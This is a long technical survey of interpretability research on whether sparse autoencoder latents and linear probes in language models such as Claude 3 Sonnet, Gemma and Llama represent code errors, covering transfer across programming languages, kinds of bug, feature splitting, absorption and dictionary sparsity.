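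If latents captured what a program does regardless of its language, matching programs by their latents should work much better than comparing words. On Gemma 2 9B, 73.2% of the top six candidates were correct matches with latents, compared with 68.0% with the plain residual stream and 74.5% when comparing only weighted word counts. The query program is itself a candidate and counts as a match, which raises all three figures. Yang and colleagues point out that the translations share variable names, so the latents could have matched programs largely by those names.

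In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single latent can detect a variable's role, such as a "stepper", which moves through a predictable series of values, or a "gatherer", which adds up a total. This is closer to the problem of error latents because a role, like an undefined name, depends on how several places in the code relate to each other. The test set had 4,238 pairs of variables from C, C++, JavaScript and Python, each with one variable that has the role and a similar one without that label.

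| Detector | AUROC on matched pairs | Share of edited pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the residual stream | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| Classifier on 64 latents | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| Best single latent | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

The ranges cover five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the edited pairs, a small change to the code removes the role, and the detector should give the original the higher score. Single latents did this less often than a classifier that used only character sequences from the code, which scored 0.750. The residual stream contained much more information about roles than any one latent. So if an error latent doesn't activate on JavaScript, the model may still have detected the error.

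Vasson and colleagues also report large differences between languages. Even with training examples from every language, the AUROC for steppers was 0.972 in Python and only 0.682 in JavaScript. A shared representation with exceptions would produce a gap like this, but so could differences in coding style or errors in the labels. Programmers write loops differently in the two languages, and the researchers warn that they can't fully separate the effect of language from that of coding style. An automatic program assigned the role labels, and a check by human readers showed that it found only 58% of the steppers. If it missed more of them in JavaScript, a good detector would score worse there. The researchers leave for future work the question of transfer to languages absent from the training set.

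The results also suggest where in the code to record an error latent's activation. The classifier on the residual stream put 0.495 to 0.594 of edited pairs in the right order at the variable's own name, but 0.790 to 0.915 at the end of the statement. Languages differ in where they put the information that shows whether the code is wrong, so comparing activations only at the faulty token could make a difference in word order look like a difference in which languages the latent covers.

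### Error detectors trained on one language and tested on another

*CodeCircuit* (2026) is the only study here that tests whether error detection transfers between languages. He, Zhao and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B write solutions to the same exercises in Python, Java and C++, and had GPT-4o mark each line as correct or faulty. For each line, they built a graph of how the model's latents influence one another and the next token. The latents came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer adds to the residual stream.

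They reduced each graph to summary statistics, such as the number of active latents and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier on these. The table gives its AUROC for every combination of languages. The last row gives the best result from eight simpler methods, such as using the model's confidence in its own tokens.

| Training language | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
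|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.622 | 0.571 |
| Java | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.593 |
| C++ | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.722 |
| Best simpler method | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |

He and colleagues describe the transfer as robust because every classifier beats one simpler method, the probability of the model's top token. The result is less impressive when compared with the best simpler method in each language. On C++, the classifier trained on Java only matches that method, and the one trained on Python does worse.

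Transfer is also uneven, and weaker than it should be if the classifiers had found a universal signature of faulty code. If 0.5 is chance, the classifier trained on Python keeps about two thirds of the achievable margin above chance on Java (0.122 out of 0.181), but the one trained on Java keeps less than a fifth on Python (0.054 out of 0.299).

The study can't settle whether the three languages share one error latent or have separate ones, because its summary statistics cover how many latents are active and how they connect, but not which latents they are. The same error latent could fire in all three languages while the rest of the graph differs, for example because Java needs more text around each function. The classifier would then transfer badly even though the languages shared the error latent.

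### Languages with direct evidence

The only direct evidence that an error latent covers several languages comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Outside Python, that evidence consists of one typo in C, one in Scheme, and a few training excerpts without correct versions for comparison. The Java results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* come mostly from classifiers that combine many latents.

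The Claude results are evidence that error latents are not all specific to one programming language, at least for undefined names. They don't show whether a latent is fully shared across languages or has exceptions, because nobody has measured how often it fires in any language.

No one appears to have published a test of an error latent on JavaScript. Such a test would be especially informative because JavaScript accepts so much code that Python rejects. A tester could build the pairs from the JavaScript programs in XLCoST and the corpus of Vasson and colleagues.

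## Which kinds of mistake one latent covers

A latent can mark an error only if the model has detected it, at least tentatively, by the layer the dictionary covers. The computation needed for detection depends on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | What the model has to work out | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Whether the text still fits the grammar | `5 * / 3` | A bracket that opens forty lines earlier and never closes |
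| Name error | Whether anything defines the name | A misspelt parameter one line below the correct spelling | A name that may come from `from helpers import *` |
| Type error | What type each value has | `"5" - 1` | Subtracting 1 from the result of a function in another file |
| Runtime failure | What value an expression takes | `1 / 0` | Dividing by a counter that stays at zero if the list is empty |
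| Logical error | What the programmer wanted | A function named `add` that subtracts | A discount that the program applies before tax instead of after it |

An error's kind doesn't always determine how hard it is to detect. Subtraction in a function named `add` is a logical error, but it is probably easier for a model to detect than a runtime error that occurs only when a list is empty. A latent that fires on `1 / 0` but misses most logical errors may therefore be missing hard errors of every kind, not logical errors in particular. Testing which kinds a latent covers requires easy and hard examples of each kind.

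Logical errors still differ from syntax, name, type and runtime errors, which break language rules that are the same in every program. A logical error breaks no such rule, so the model has to compare the code with something that indicates its purpose, such as a name, comment, test or specification. For example, the version of `last` that returns the second-to-last item would be correct if it were named `second_to_last`.

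| Function name | Returns `items[len(items) - 1]` | Returns `items[len(items) - 2]` |
|---|---|---|
| `last` | correct | wrong |
| `second_to_last` | wrong | correct |

These four functions make a good test of what a latent responds to. A latent that responds to the name fires on both functions in a row, and one that responds to the number fires on both in a column. Only a latent that depends on whether the name and number match fires on both wrong functions and neither correct one. If the function were called `f` and had no comment, there would be nothing to compare the code with, so no reader could tell whether it was wrong.

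There is some reason to expect one latent to cover several of the five kinds of error, but not all of them. Python prints a report that begins with "Traceback" for name errors, type errors and runtime failures. It prints a report without that word for a syntax error typed at the prompt, and no report for a logical error. A latent that helped the model predict a traceback would therefore cover the first three kinds and miss the other two.

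That is close to the list of cases Templeton and colleagues found for the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They compiled the list by browsing, so the match could be accidental. The feature also fires on a call with a negative count, which raises no error.

### Off-by-one errors

An off-by-one error is a mistake of one position in a count, an index or a loop. *Using Distributed Representation of Code for Bug Detection* (2019) treats it as a mix-up of `<` and `<=` or of `>` and `>=`. Such errors are hard to find because the right operator usually depends on the context. According to that paper, most of them cause a read outside the array and a crash, but some corrupt memory without crashing the program.

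Here is a correct function for adding up a list, which returns 20 for [4, 7, 9]:

```python
def total(items):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(items)):
        s += items[i]
    return s
```

Changing the loop can make it read one item too many or skip the first item. The table gives the result of each change for the same three numbers.

| Change to the loop | Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
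| Reads one past the end | `range(len(items) + 1)`: IndexError | `i <= n`: undefined behavior, perhaps a wrong total, perhaps a crash | `i <= items.length`: returns `NaN` |
| Skips the first item | `range(1, len(items))`: returns 16 | `i = 1`: returns 16 | `let i = 1`: returns 16 |

JavaScript returns `undefined` for the missing fourth item, and adding that to a number gives `NaN`, which stands for "not a number". The program then keeps running.

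Suppose a dictionary contained three latents, one for code that will crash, one for unusual code and one for wrong code. All three would activate on the Python loop that runs too far, but only some of them would activate in most other cases.

| Code | "This will crash" | "This is unusual" | "This is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one past the end, Python | fires | fires | fires |
| Reads one past the end, C | may fire | may fire | fires |
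| Reads one past the end, JavaScript | silent | may fire | fires |
| Skips the first item, any of the three | silent | probably silent | fires |
| Correct function that raises an error on purpose | fires | silent | silent |
| Correct but rare code, such as `items[~0]` for the last item | silent | fires | silent |

The loop that skips the first item is the most useful of these cases, because only a latent for wrong code should fire on it. Many correct loops also start at position 1. A loop that finds the largest item, for example, often starts there because the first item is already stored for comparison. The operator `<=` is also common in C and JavaScript, where loops that count from 1 use it, so a latent for unusual code may miss the loop that runs too far in those languages.

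The position in the function where the tester records the activation also matters. When the model reads `range(1, len(items))`, the code is not yet wrong, because the function could still end with `return s + items[0]`. The error is certain only once the last line returns `s` alone. The loop with `len(items) + 1` becomes wrong a little earlier, at `items[i]`. Until then, the programmer might have wanted slices such as `items[:i]`, which are valid for every value in that range. A tester who looked only at the edited token would miss a latent that activates only once the error is certain.

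No one seems to have published a test of any latent on off-by-one bugs. The nearest case is the GPT-2 latent in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* that is active near a stray slash, but it may respond only to the joining of text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies "off-by-one addition", which is an arithmetic task and not a program bug. The model infers from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 that it should add one to every sum.

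### Directions that separate correct from incorrect programs

Probes provide more evidence than latents on whether models represent wrong code. A probe is a small classifier, often a single direction, that researchers train to predict a labeled property from a model's activations. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

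They used Python tasks from HumanEval, which contains short self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, which contains harder ones that use external libraries. For each task they took the benchmark's reference solution and three attempts that failed the tests, all written by other language models. One task is to sum the odd numbers at even positions, and a failed attempt loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`. It starts at position 1 instead of 0, an off-by-one error that raises no exception. CodeLlama 7B gave this program a higher probability than the correct one.

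To find the direction, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues ran a correct and an incorrect program for the same task through the model and subtracted one residual stream from the other at the last token. They repeated this for a tenth of the tasks and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They used another tenth to choose the layer. On the remaining tasks, the probe chose one of four programs by its position along the direction. With the best choice of fitting data for each model, it chose the correct program in 41% to 63% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for random choice on BigCodeBench and 30.6% on HumanEval.

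In a second experiment, each model wrote ten solutions per task, and the same kind of probe chose one of them. The table compares the two experiments for directions fitted on the benchmark in question.

| Benchmark and model | Reference among three failed attempts: probe | Same choice by the model's own probability | Model's own ten solutions: probe | Same choice at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
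| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 51.1% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.4% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 50.3% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 56.3% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| HumanEval, Mistral | 49.3% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.7% | 36.8% | 85.1% | 64.5% |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 41.4% | 21.3% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
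| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 44.0% | 36.5% | 63.6% | 76.9% |

In the first experiment, the correct choice is always the benchmark's reference solution and the three wrong ones always come from language models, so a direction could do well by detecting the style of the reference solutions rather than correctness. On BigCodeBench, the models rated the reference as the most probable of the four programs about 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that this style is easy to detect.

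When every candidate comes from the same model, this cue largely disappears, and the probe loses most of its success. On BigCodeBench the probe did slightly worse than a random pick for all four models. The gaps are three to eight tasks out of 367, too small to show that the probe is harmful, but there is no sign that it helps. On HumanEval it clearly helped only Qwen, whose own probabilities already reached 80.2%.

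Directions fitted on a small synthetic set did somewhat better. A single language model wrote both the correct and incorrect solutions in that set, which removes the difference in authorship. These directions beat a random pick in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by small margins, although each fit used only five tasks. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether their probe detects the logic of the code or surface patterns that correlate with correctness. The failed attempts also include programs that crash, so none of these figures is specific to logical errors.

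### Programs that differ in a single edit

In a follow-up study, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) removed most of the accidental differences between the programs by taking correct solutions and introducing one small fault into each. Their 20 kinds of edit include replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, `a` with `a + 1` and `x = 5` with `x = 6`, so some of the faults are off-by-one errors. They kept only the edited programs that failed the tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

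They also found that a simpler way of computing the direction usually works better. It subtracts the average residual stream for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{incorrect}}, \qquad \text{score}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The table gives the accuracy of such directions, averaged over the four models and several ways of prompting them and reading the stream.

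| Benchmark | Fitted and tested on single edits | Fitted on single edits, tested on the choice of one in four | Fitted on failed attempts, tested on the choice of one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

The single-edit test uses one faulty version per task, so guessing would presumably get 50%. A direction can separate a program from its faulty copy fairly well, but on BigCodeBench the same direction is worse than guessing at picking out the reference solution when it is mixed with three failed attempts. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raises its accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

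Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from an altered copy of it and judging independent attempts are different abilities. In any test built on minimal pairs, an error latent could therefore fire on the faulty version in every pair and still be of little use on bugs in code that nobody has paired with a correct version.

Style could also explain part of the gap on BigCodeBench, because a direction fitted on single edits can't identify the reference solutions by their author's style. But when a language model rewrote many of the faulty programs without changing their behavior, giving these a different author from the correct ones, accuracy on the one-in-four choice was 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval. Both figures barely changed, which counts against this explanation.

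The HumanEval result is better evidence that models represent something about correctness. The direction came from pairs that differ in one edit, and it picked the correct program nearly twice as often as guessing would. But not all the edits are logical errors. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues blocked edits that would cause an obvious TypeError, but the most common edit on BigCodeBench, at about 31%, was deleting a statement, which causes a name error if the statement defines a variable. Other edits produce odd code such as `if True:`, which a direction for unusual code could detect.

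Accuracy also depended heavily on where researchers read the stream. On BigCodeBench, with neutral prompts and directions fitted on failed attempts, accuracy was 71% to 77% using the average over the response and 48% to 54% using only the last token. On HumanEval the last token did better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64% for the average. If error latents behave similarly, a tester who records only the last token could wrongly conclude that a latent doesn't cover a kind of error.

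### Syntax errors and single-statement bugs

Neither of these studies compares kinds of error. *Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because its datasets separate syntax errors from other bugs. The researchers fed the residual stream of Llama 3.2 11B into one additional attention layer and trained that layer to predict whether a function contains a bug. The training labels didn't include the bug's location. After training, the researchers added up the attention that the layer paid to each line, and counted a success if the line with the highest total was faulty.

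They compared this with a linear probe, which applies one direction to every token. A linear probe is closer to a latent, because a sparse autoencoder's encoder also applies the same weights to the residual stream at every token.

| Dataset | Kind of bug | Random line | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Python | syntax errors | 10.0% | 37.3% | 57.5% |
| GitHub-Java | syntax errors | 13.4% | 30.0% | 56.8% |
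| DeepFix (C) | beginners' syntax errors | 3.8% | 14.0% | 48.1% |
| TSSB-3M (Python) | single-statement bugs | 6.9% | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| ManySStuBs4J (Java) | single-statement bugs | 12.4% | 23.5% | 29.1% |

In both Python and Java, the attention probe located syntax errors about twice as often as single-statement bugs. Program length may explain part of the gap in Python, where programs with syntax errors average 9 lines and those with single-statement bugs average 25. It can't explain the gap in Java, where the programs with single-statement bugs are shorter. The probe also had more than twice as many training examples of single-statement bugs in each language, so these bugs seem harder to locate from Llama's activations, at least with this method. The gap is smaller for the linear probe, especially in Java.

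The collections of single-statement bugs include more than logical errors. They contain wrong numbers, wrong operators and swapped arguments, which often give a wrong result without a crash, but also calls with too few arguments, which raise an error when Python runs them. Off-by-one errors probably fall mostly under wrong numbers and wrong operators, but the published accuracies combine all types. The results therefore show that models carry some information about bugs that the parser accepts, but not how much of it concerns wrong results.

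Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) report what looks like the opposite pattern in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They collected 22,714 runs in which one of two open models edited real software over many steps, and trained linear probes on the residual stream from those runs. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 when predicting whether the current code passes all its tests, and up to 0.78 when predicting whether it parses. On one of the two benchmarks, the AUROC for parsing stayed below 0.60.

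Silva and colleagues attribute the weak result for parsing to a shortage of examples with broken syntax, since more than 92% of the program versions on that benchmark parse. The strong result may come partly from the probe detecting test results already in the text, because a coding agent runs tests and reads their output as it works.

The probes also did better than chance up to about 25 steps before an edit. The faulty code doesn't exist at that point, so the probes must be detecting something else, such as the difficulty of the task. Tahimic and Cheng's latent has the same problem, because they read it before the model had written any code.

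### Why a probe can succeed without an error latent

Researchers train a probe on labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", so it learns whatever separates the two. They train a sparse autoencoder without these labels, so the residual stream can contain information that has no latent of its own.

This can happen when the probe combines latents that have nothing to do with errors. Suppose latent $A$ has activation 1 when a loop starts at position 1, and latent $B$ has activation 1 when the function adds up a whole list. The loop is wrong only if both are active. In a function that finds the largest item and has already stored the first one, the loop can start at position 0 or 1. A probe can compute $A + B - 1.5$ and report an error when the result is positive.

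| Loop starts at | Purpose of the function | $A + B - 1.5$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add up the list | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | find the largest item | −0.5 | no |
| 0 | add up the list | −0.5 | no |
| 0 | find the largest item | −1.5 | no |

The probe is right in all four cases, although no latent represents the error. The model need not have detected the error either, since the probe makes the comparison.

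The four functions named `last` and `second_to_last` rule out this shortcut. Let $A$ be 1 for the name `last` and $B$ be 1 for the number 2, and let the probe compute $w_A A + w_B B + b$. The result must be positive for both wrong functions, so $w_A + w_B + b > 0$ and $b > 0$. It must be zero or less for both correct ones, so $w_A + b \leq 0$ and $w_B + b \leq 0$. Adding the two conditions in each pair gives $w_A + w_B + 2b > 0$ and $w_A + w_B + 2b \leq 0$, which can't both hold. If a linear probe still succeeded on many new functions of this design, the model itself would probably have compared the name with the code.

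A sparse autoencoder may miss an error that the model has detected if the error changes the residual stream only slightly. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0) for correct code and (10, 0.5) for wrong code. A probe that reads the second number can always tell them apart. An autoencoder that reconstructs both as (10, 0) loses the distinction, but its squared error on the wrong code is only 0.25, compared with a squared length of 100.25.

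The penalty on latent activity can make it unprofitable to add a latent for such a difference. Let $a$ be the size of the difference, 0.5 in this example, and $f$ the activation of a new latent that points along it with length 1. In the notation of the training loss for Claude's dictionaries, the new latent changes the loss on wrong code by

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f - a^2 = f\,(f + \lambda - 2a)$$

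This is negative for some positive $f$ only if $a > \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a difference of 0.5 is just too small, so adding a latent for it would not reduce the loss. A missed item in a loop might well change the residual stream less than a crash does, because it affects the text that follows less.

The information a dictionary leaves out can still affect the model's predictions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary forum post on Gemma 2 2B, reports that removing the reconstruction errors from a grammar circuit destroyed the model's performance. Restoring a small group of later latents recovered the performance, so some of the missing information may reappear as latents in other layers.

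A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that weak activations of several other latents could also together represent a code error. Someone who read only the strongest examples of each latent would miss this, because the latents would be responding to something else in those examples.

The results of Vasson and colleagues on variable roles are consistent with this, since a classifier on the residual stream detected the roles much better than any single latent did. Anyone who finds no latent for skipped items should therefore fit a probe to the same programs and include a control with shuffled labels. The probes of Silva and colleagues fell to 0.50 on such a control. If the real probe does no better than the control, the model may not have the information at that layer. If it does better, the dictionary may have missed the error, or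 the probe may be combining harmless latents, as in the loop example.

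## How dictionary size and training split or hide an error latent

Whether one latent covers all code errors depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Of two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, one could have a single broad error latent and the other a dozen narrow ones. The model represents errors the same way in both cases, so the number of error latents is a poor measure of how general that representation is.

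### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is the replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. An error latent might split like this:

| Faulty code | Latent that fires in a small dictionary | Latent that fires in a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| `return left + rihgt` | code error | undefined name |
| `int *p = NULL; *p = 5;` | code error | null pointer |
| `assert 1 == 2` | code error | failed assertion |

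The three narrow latents together cover the same code as the broad one. Someone who tested only the "undefined name" latent would see it miss two of the three faults, and might conclude too quickly that the model has no general representation of errors.

This split lowers the training loss for the same reason that separate latents for Python and C errors can. Suppose every error adds a shared direction $\mathbf{g}$ of length 1 to the residual stream, and each kind of error also adds its own direction of length 0.5, at right angles to all the others. With $\lambda = 1$, replacing a single latent along $\mathbf{g}$ with a narrow latent for each kind of error, pointing along the sum of its two directions, reduces reconstruction error by 0.25 each time one fires. The penalty rises by only 0.12, because the activation increases from 1 to √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

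The narrow latents still share the direction $\mathbf{g}$, so the cosine between any two of them is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the model represented the three faults with nothing in common, the cosine would be 0. A tester can compare decoder directions to tell a split error latent from three unrelated ones.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect splitting with classifiers that use a few latents at a time. They count the second-best latent as part of a split if adding it to a classifier that uses only the best one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the method found separate latents for words that begin with a lowercase and an uppercase "L". It would also work for errors if the tester checks that each latent fires on faulty code and not on its corrected version.

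Templeton and colleagues saw splitting across their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contain latents for earthquakes that have no counterpart in the smallest, so extra latents can add concepts as well as divide existing ones. The paper describes the neighborhoods around the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict, but not the one around the code error feature.

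*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared latents for wars, pandemics and other disasters in dictionaries with 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Only the larger dictionary has a latent for Brexit, and the nearest match in the smaller ones is a general latent for historical movements. The least similar pair in the group had a cosine of 0.28, while the highest cosine among the same number of random directions was about 0.1. Two Llama error latents with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be much more similar than expected by chance.

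### How common an error has to be

A dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for a common concept than for a rare one. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names from each category. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if it appeared slightly less than once every $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of live latents.

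| Claude dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | about 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| Middle | about 2.7 million | about once in 3 million tokens |
| Largest | about 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

Suppose undefined names occur once in 200,000 tokens, writes to a null pointer once in 5 million, and off-by-one errors in Scheme once in a billion. All three dictionaries would probably have a latent for undefined names, but probably only the largest would have one for null pointer writes. A latent for the Scheme errors would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. These frequencies are invented. Real ones are hard to obtain because undefined names, unlike the word "Paris", can't be counted with a text search.

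If the same relation held for Gemma, a dictionary with 16,000 latents would have latents only for concepts that occur at least about once in 16,000 tokens. Most specific bugs are probably much rarer than that, while words like "exception" are common in correct code. This might be one reason so many Gemma labels mention error handling.

A model can know a concept that has no latent of its own in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A combination of broader latents can also represent a concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. A null pointer error could similarly activate one latent for pointers and another for errors.

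A larger dictionary may also use its extra latents on concepts it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. In one simulation with a common feature that behaves this way, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. If a model represents errors on a continuous scale, such as severity, extra latents might divide that scale more finely instead of representing rarer kinds of error. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether dictionaries trained on real language models use their latents this way.

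It is also unclear how often a latent from a small dictionary reappears in a larger one. For 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had published from the smallest Claude dictionary, a reader on the forum LessWrong found 7 with related entries among those published from the largest. Another reader replied that Anthropic's list was probably not exhaustive, and gave 80% odds that at least some of the missing latents had counterparts in the largest dictionary. The count of 7 is therefore best read as a minimum. Comparing the decoder directions of all the latents would give a better count, but this requires access to the full dictionaries.

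### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent stays silent on some cases because a narrower latent represents both the general concept and the special case. Suppose the first number in the residual stream represents "error" and the second "division by zero". An undefined name gives (1, 0), and `1 / 0` gives (1, 1), because every division by zero is also an error. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

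| Dictionary | Decoder directions | General latent at `1 / 0` | Narrow latent at `1 / 0` | Penalty at `1 / 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

Absorption has the lower penalty, so training favors it. The general latent only needs an encoder row of (1, −1), which gives 1 for the undefined name and 0 for the division. Its decoder direction is still a clean one for errors, and the examples that activate it most strongly would all be errors. Only a test on division by zero would show that the latent doesn't activate there.

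The code error feature in Claude does fire on `1 / 0`, but a tester might well find a gap like this in another dictionary and conclude that the latent fails to generalize. That conclusion would be right if the model didn't represent division by zero as an error at all, so that the stream was (0, 1). To tell the two cases apart, one can add up how much all the related latents contribute along the general error direction $\mathbf{g}$:

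$$e(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \cdot \mathbf{g}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ has length 1 and could be the general latent's decoder direction or a probe trained on many kinds of error.

| Case | Stream at `1 / 0` | General latent | Narrow latent | Cosine of narrow latent with $\mathbf{g}$ | Sum $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
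| Failure to generalize | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights matter because the narrow latent fires in both cases, so an unweighted sum of activations would be positive in both. The same weighted sum could help with a latent that covers errors in most languages but not JavaScript, since a separate latent might have absorbed the JavaScript errors.

Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary detects words that begin with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, a latent for the word "short", fires instead. Its cosine with a probe for "starts with S" is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly. The two latents therefore contribute similar amounts along the probe direction, and comparing only their cosines would understate latent 1085's contribution.

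They then switched off latent 1085, which affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe direction from the latent. Most of the evidence comes from switching the latent off, because low cosines can arise by chance. Chanin and colleagues accept an absorbing latent with a cosine as low as 0.025, and random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02.

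Across Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend for two other types of autoencoder. So a larger dictionary may have more error latents but a less reliable general error latent.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that later versions of the test don't require switching latents off, because they measure each latent's contribution to the probe direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts absorption as full only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the signal along the probe direction.

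Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a mean full absorption score of 0.08 and an average of 1.16 latents per letter for the 16,384-latent dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Full absorption is uncommon there by this measure, but the score excludes cases where the main latent still fires weakly. The definition of absorption also varies between papers. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the term for a shared direction that replaces the specific ones.

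Almost all of these scores concern the first letters of words. Every word has a first letter, while most code has no error, so the rate for error latents, which no one appears to have measured, could be quite different.

### Too few active latents

The number of latents that may fire at each token also affects what each latent represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from five known features, with an average of two active at a time. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each contained part of the first feature.

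This mixing lowers the training loss. A larger example had 50 features, 11 of them active on average, and an autoencoder restricted to 5 active latents. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. An active latent that includes part of a correlated feature can partly reconstruct that feature when the feature's own latent isn't allowed to fire.

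Errors are correlated with other things in text, such as terminal sessions, error reports and requests for help. If L0 is too low, an error latent may contain part of the direction for each of these. It could then fire on correct code at a Python prompt, and clamping it could make the model write terminal output for reasons unrelated to errors. Similarly, if errors are rare in polished library code, the latent could contain a negative component for such code and fail to fire on bugs in it.

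Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best results on a set of classification tasks using dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with an L0 of about 200. Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama have L0s of 91 and 121, Llama Scope was trained with an L0 of 50, and the Gemma dictionary on Neuronpedia has an L0 of about 80. All of these may be too low, although the best L0 for a 70-billion-parameter model could differ from that for a small one. The best L0 also depends on the task. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma Scope at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer.

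Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions as a warning sign, because latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. This complicates the test for splitting, since two error latents could have a high cosine because both contain part of the direction for "terminal session", even if they don't share a direction for errors. Testing them on code in plain files would help distinguish these explanations.

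### Training text, layer and random seed

The training text determines how often each error appears in the autoencoder's training. If the relation between frequency and dictionary size holds for errors, halving the share of code in the text would double the number of live latents needed before one represents null pointer errors. The mix of programming languages matters in the same way. A fairly small dictionary could contain a latent for Python errors, while errors in Scheme activate only a general latent or none.

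Zhengfu He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope dictionaries on SlimPajama, keeping its proportions of GitHub code and StackExchange posts. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens, so no error in the training text depends on a definition further back than that. In the last 1,024 tokens of 8,192-token documents, the reconstruction error was only 12% higher than on the training data, but this average could hide a larger loss for rare latents.

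Templeton and colleagues selected latents that were active on Python and found that some of those for basic elements of code also fired on Java but not on Haskell, which is less similar to Python. The code error feature was their only concrete example of a more abstract latent that spans many languages. Nobody has separated the effect of the training text from the effect of the model in these results, because Anthropic trained Claude's dictionaries on text much like Claude's pretraining data.

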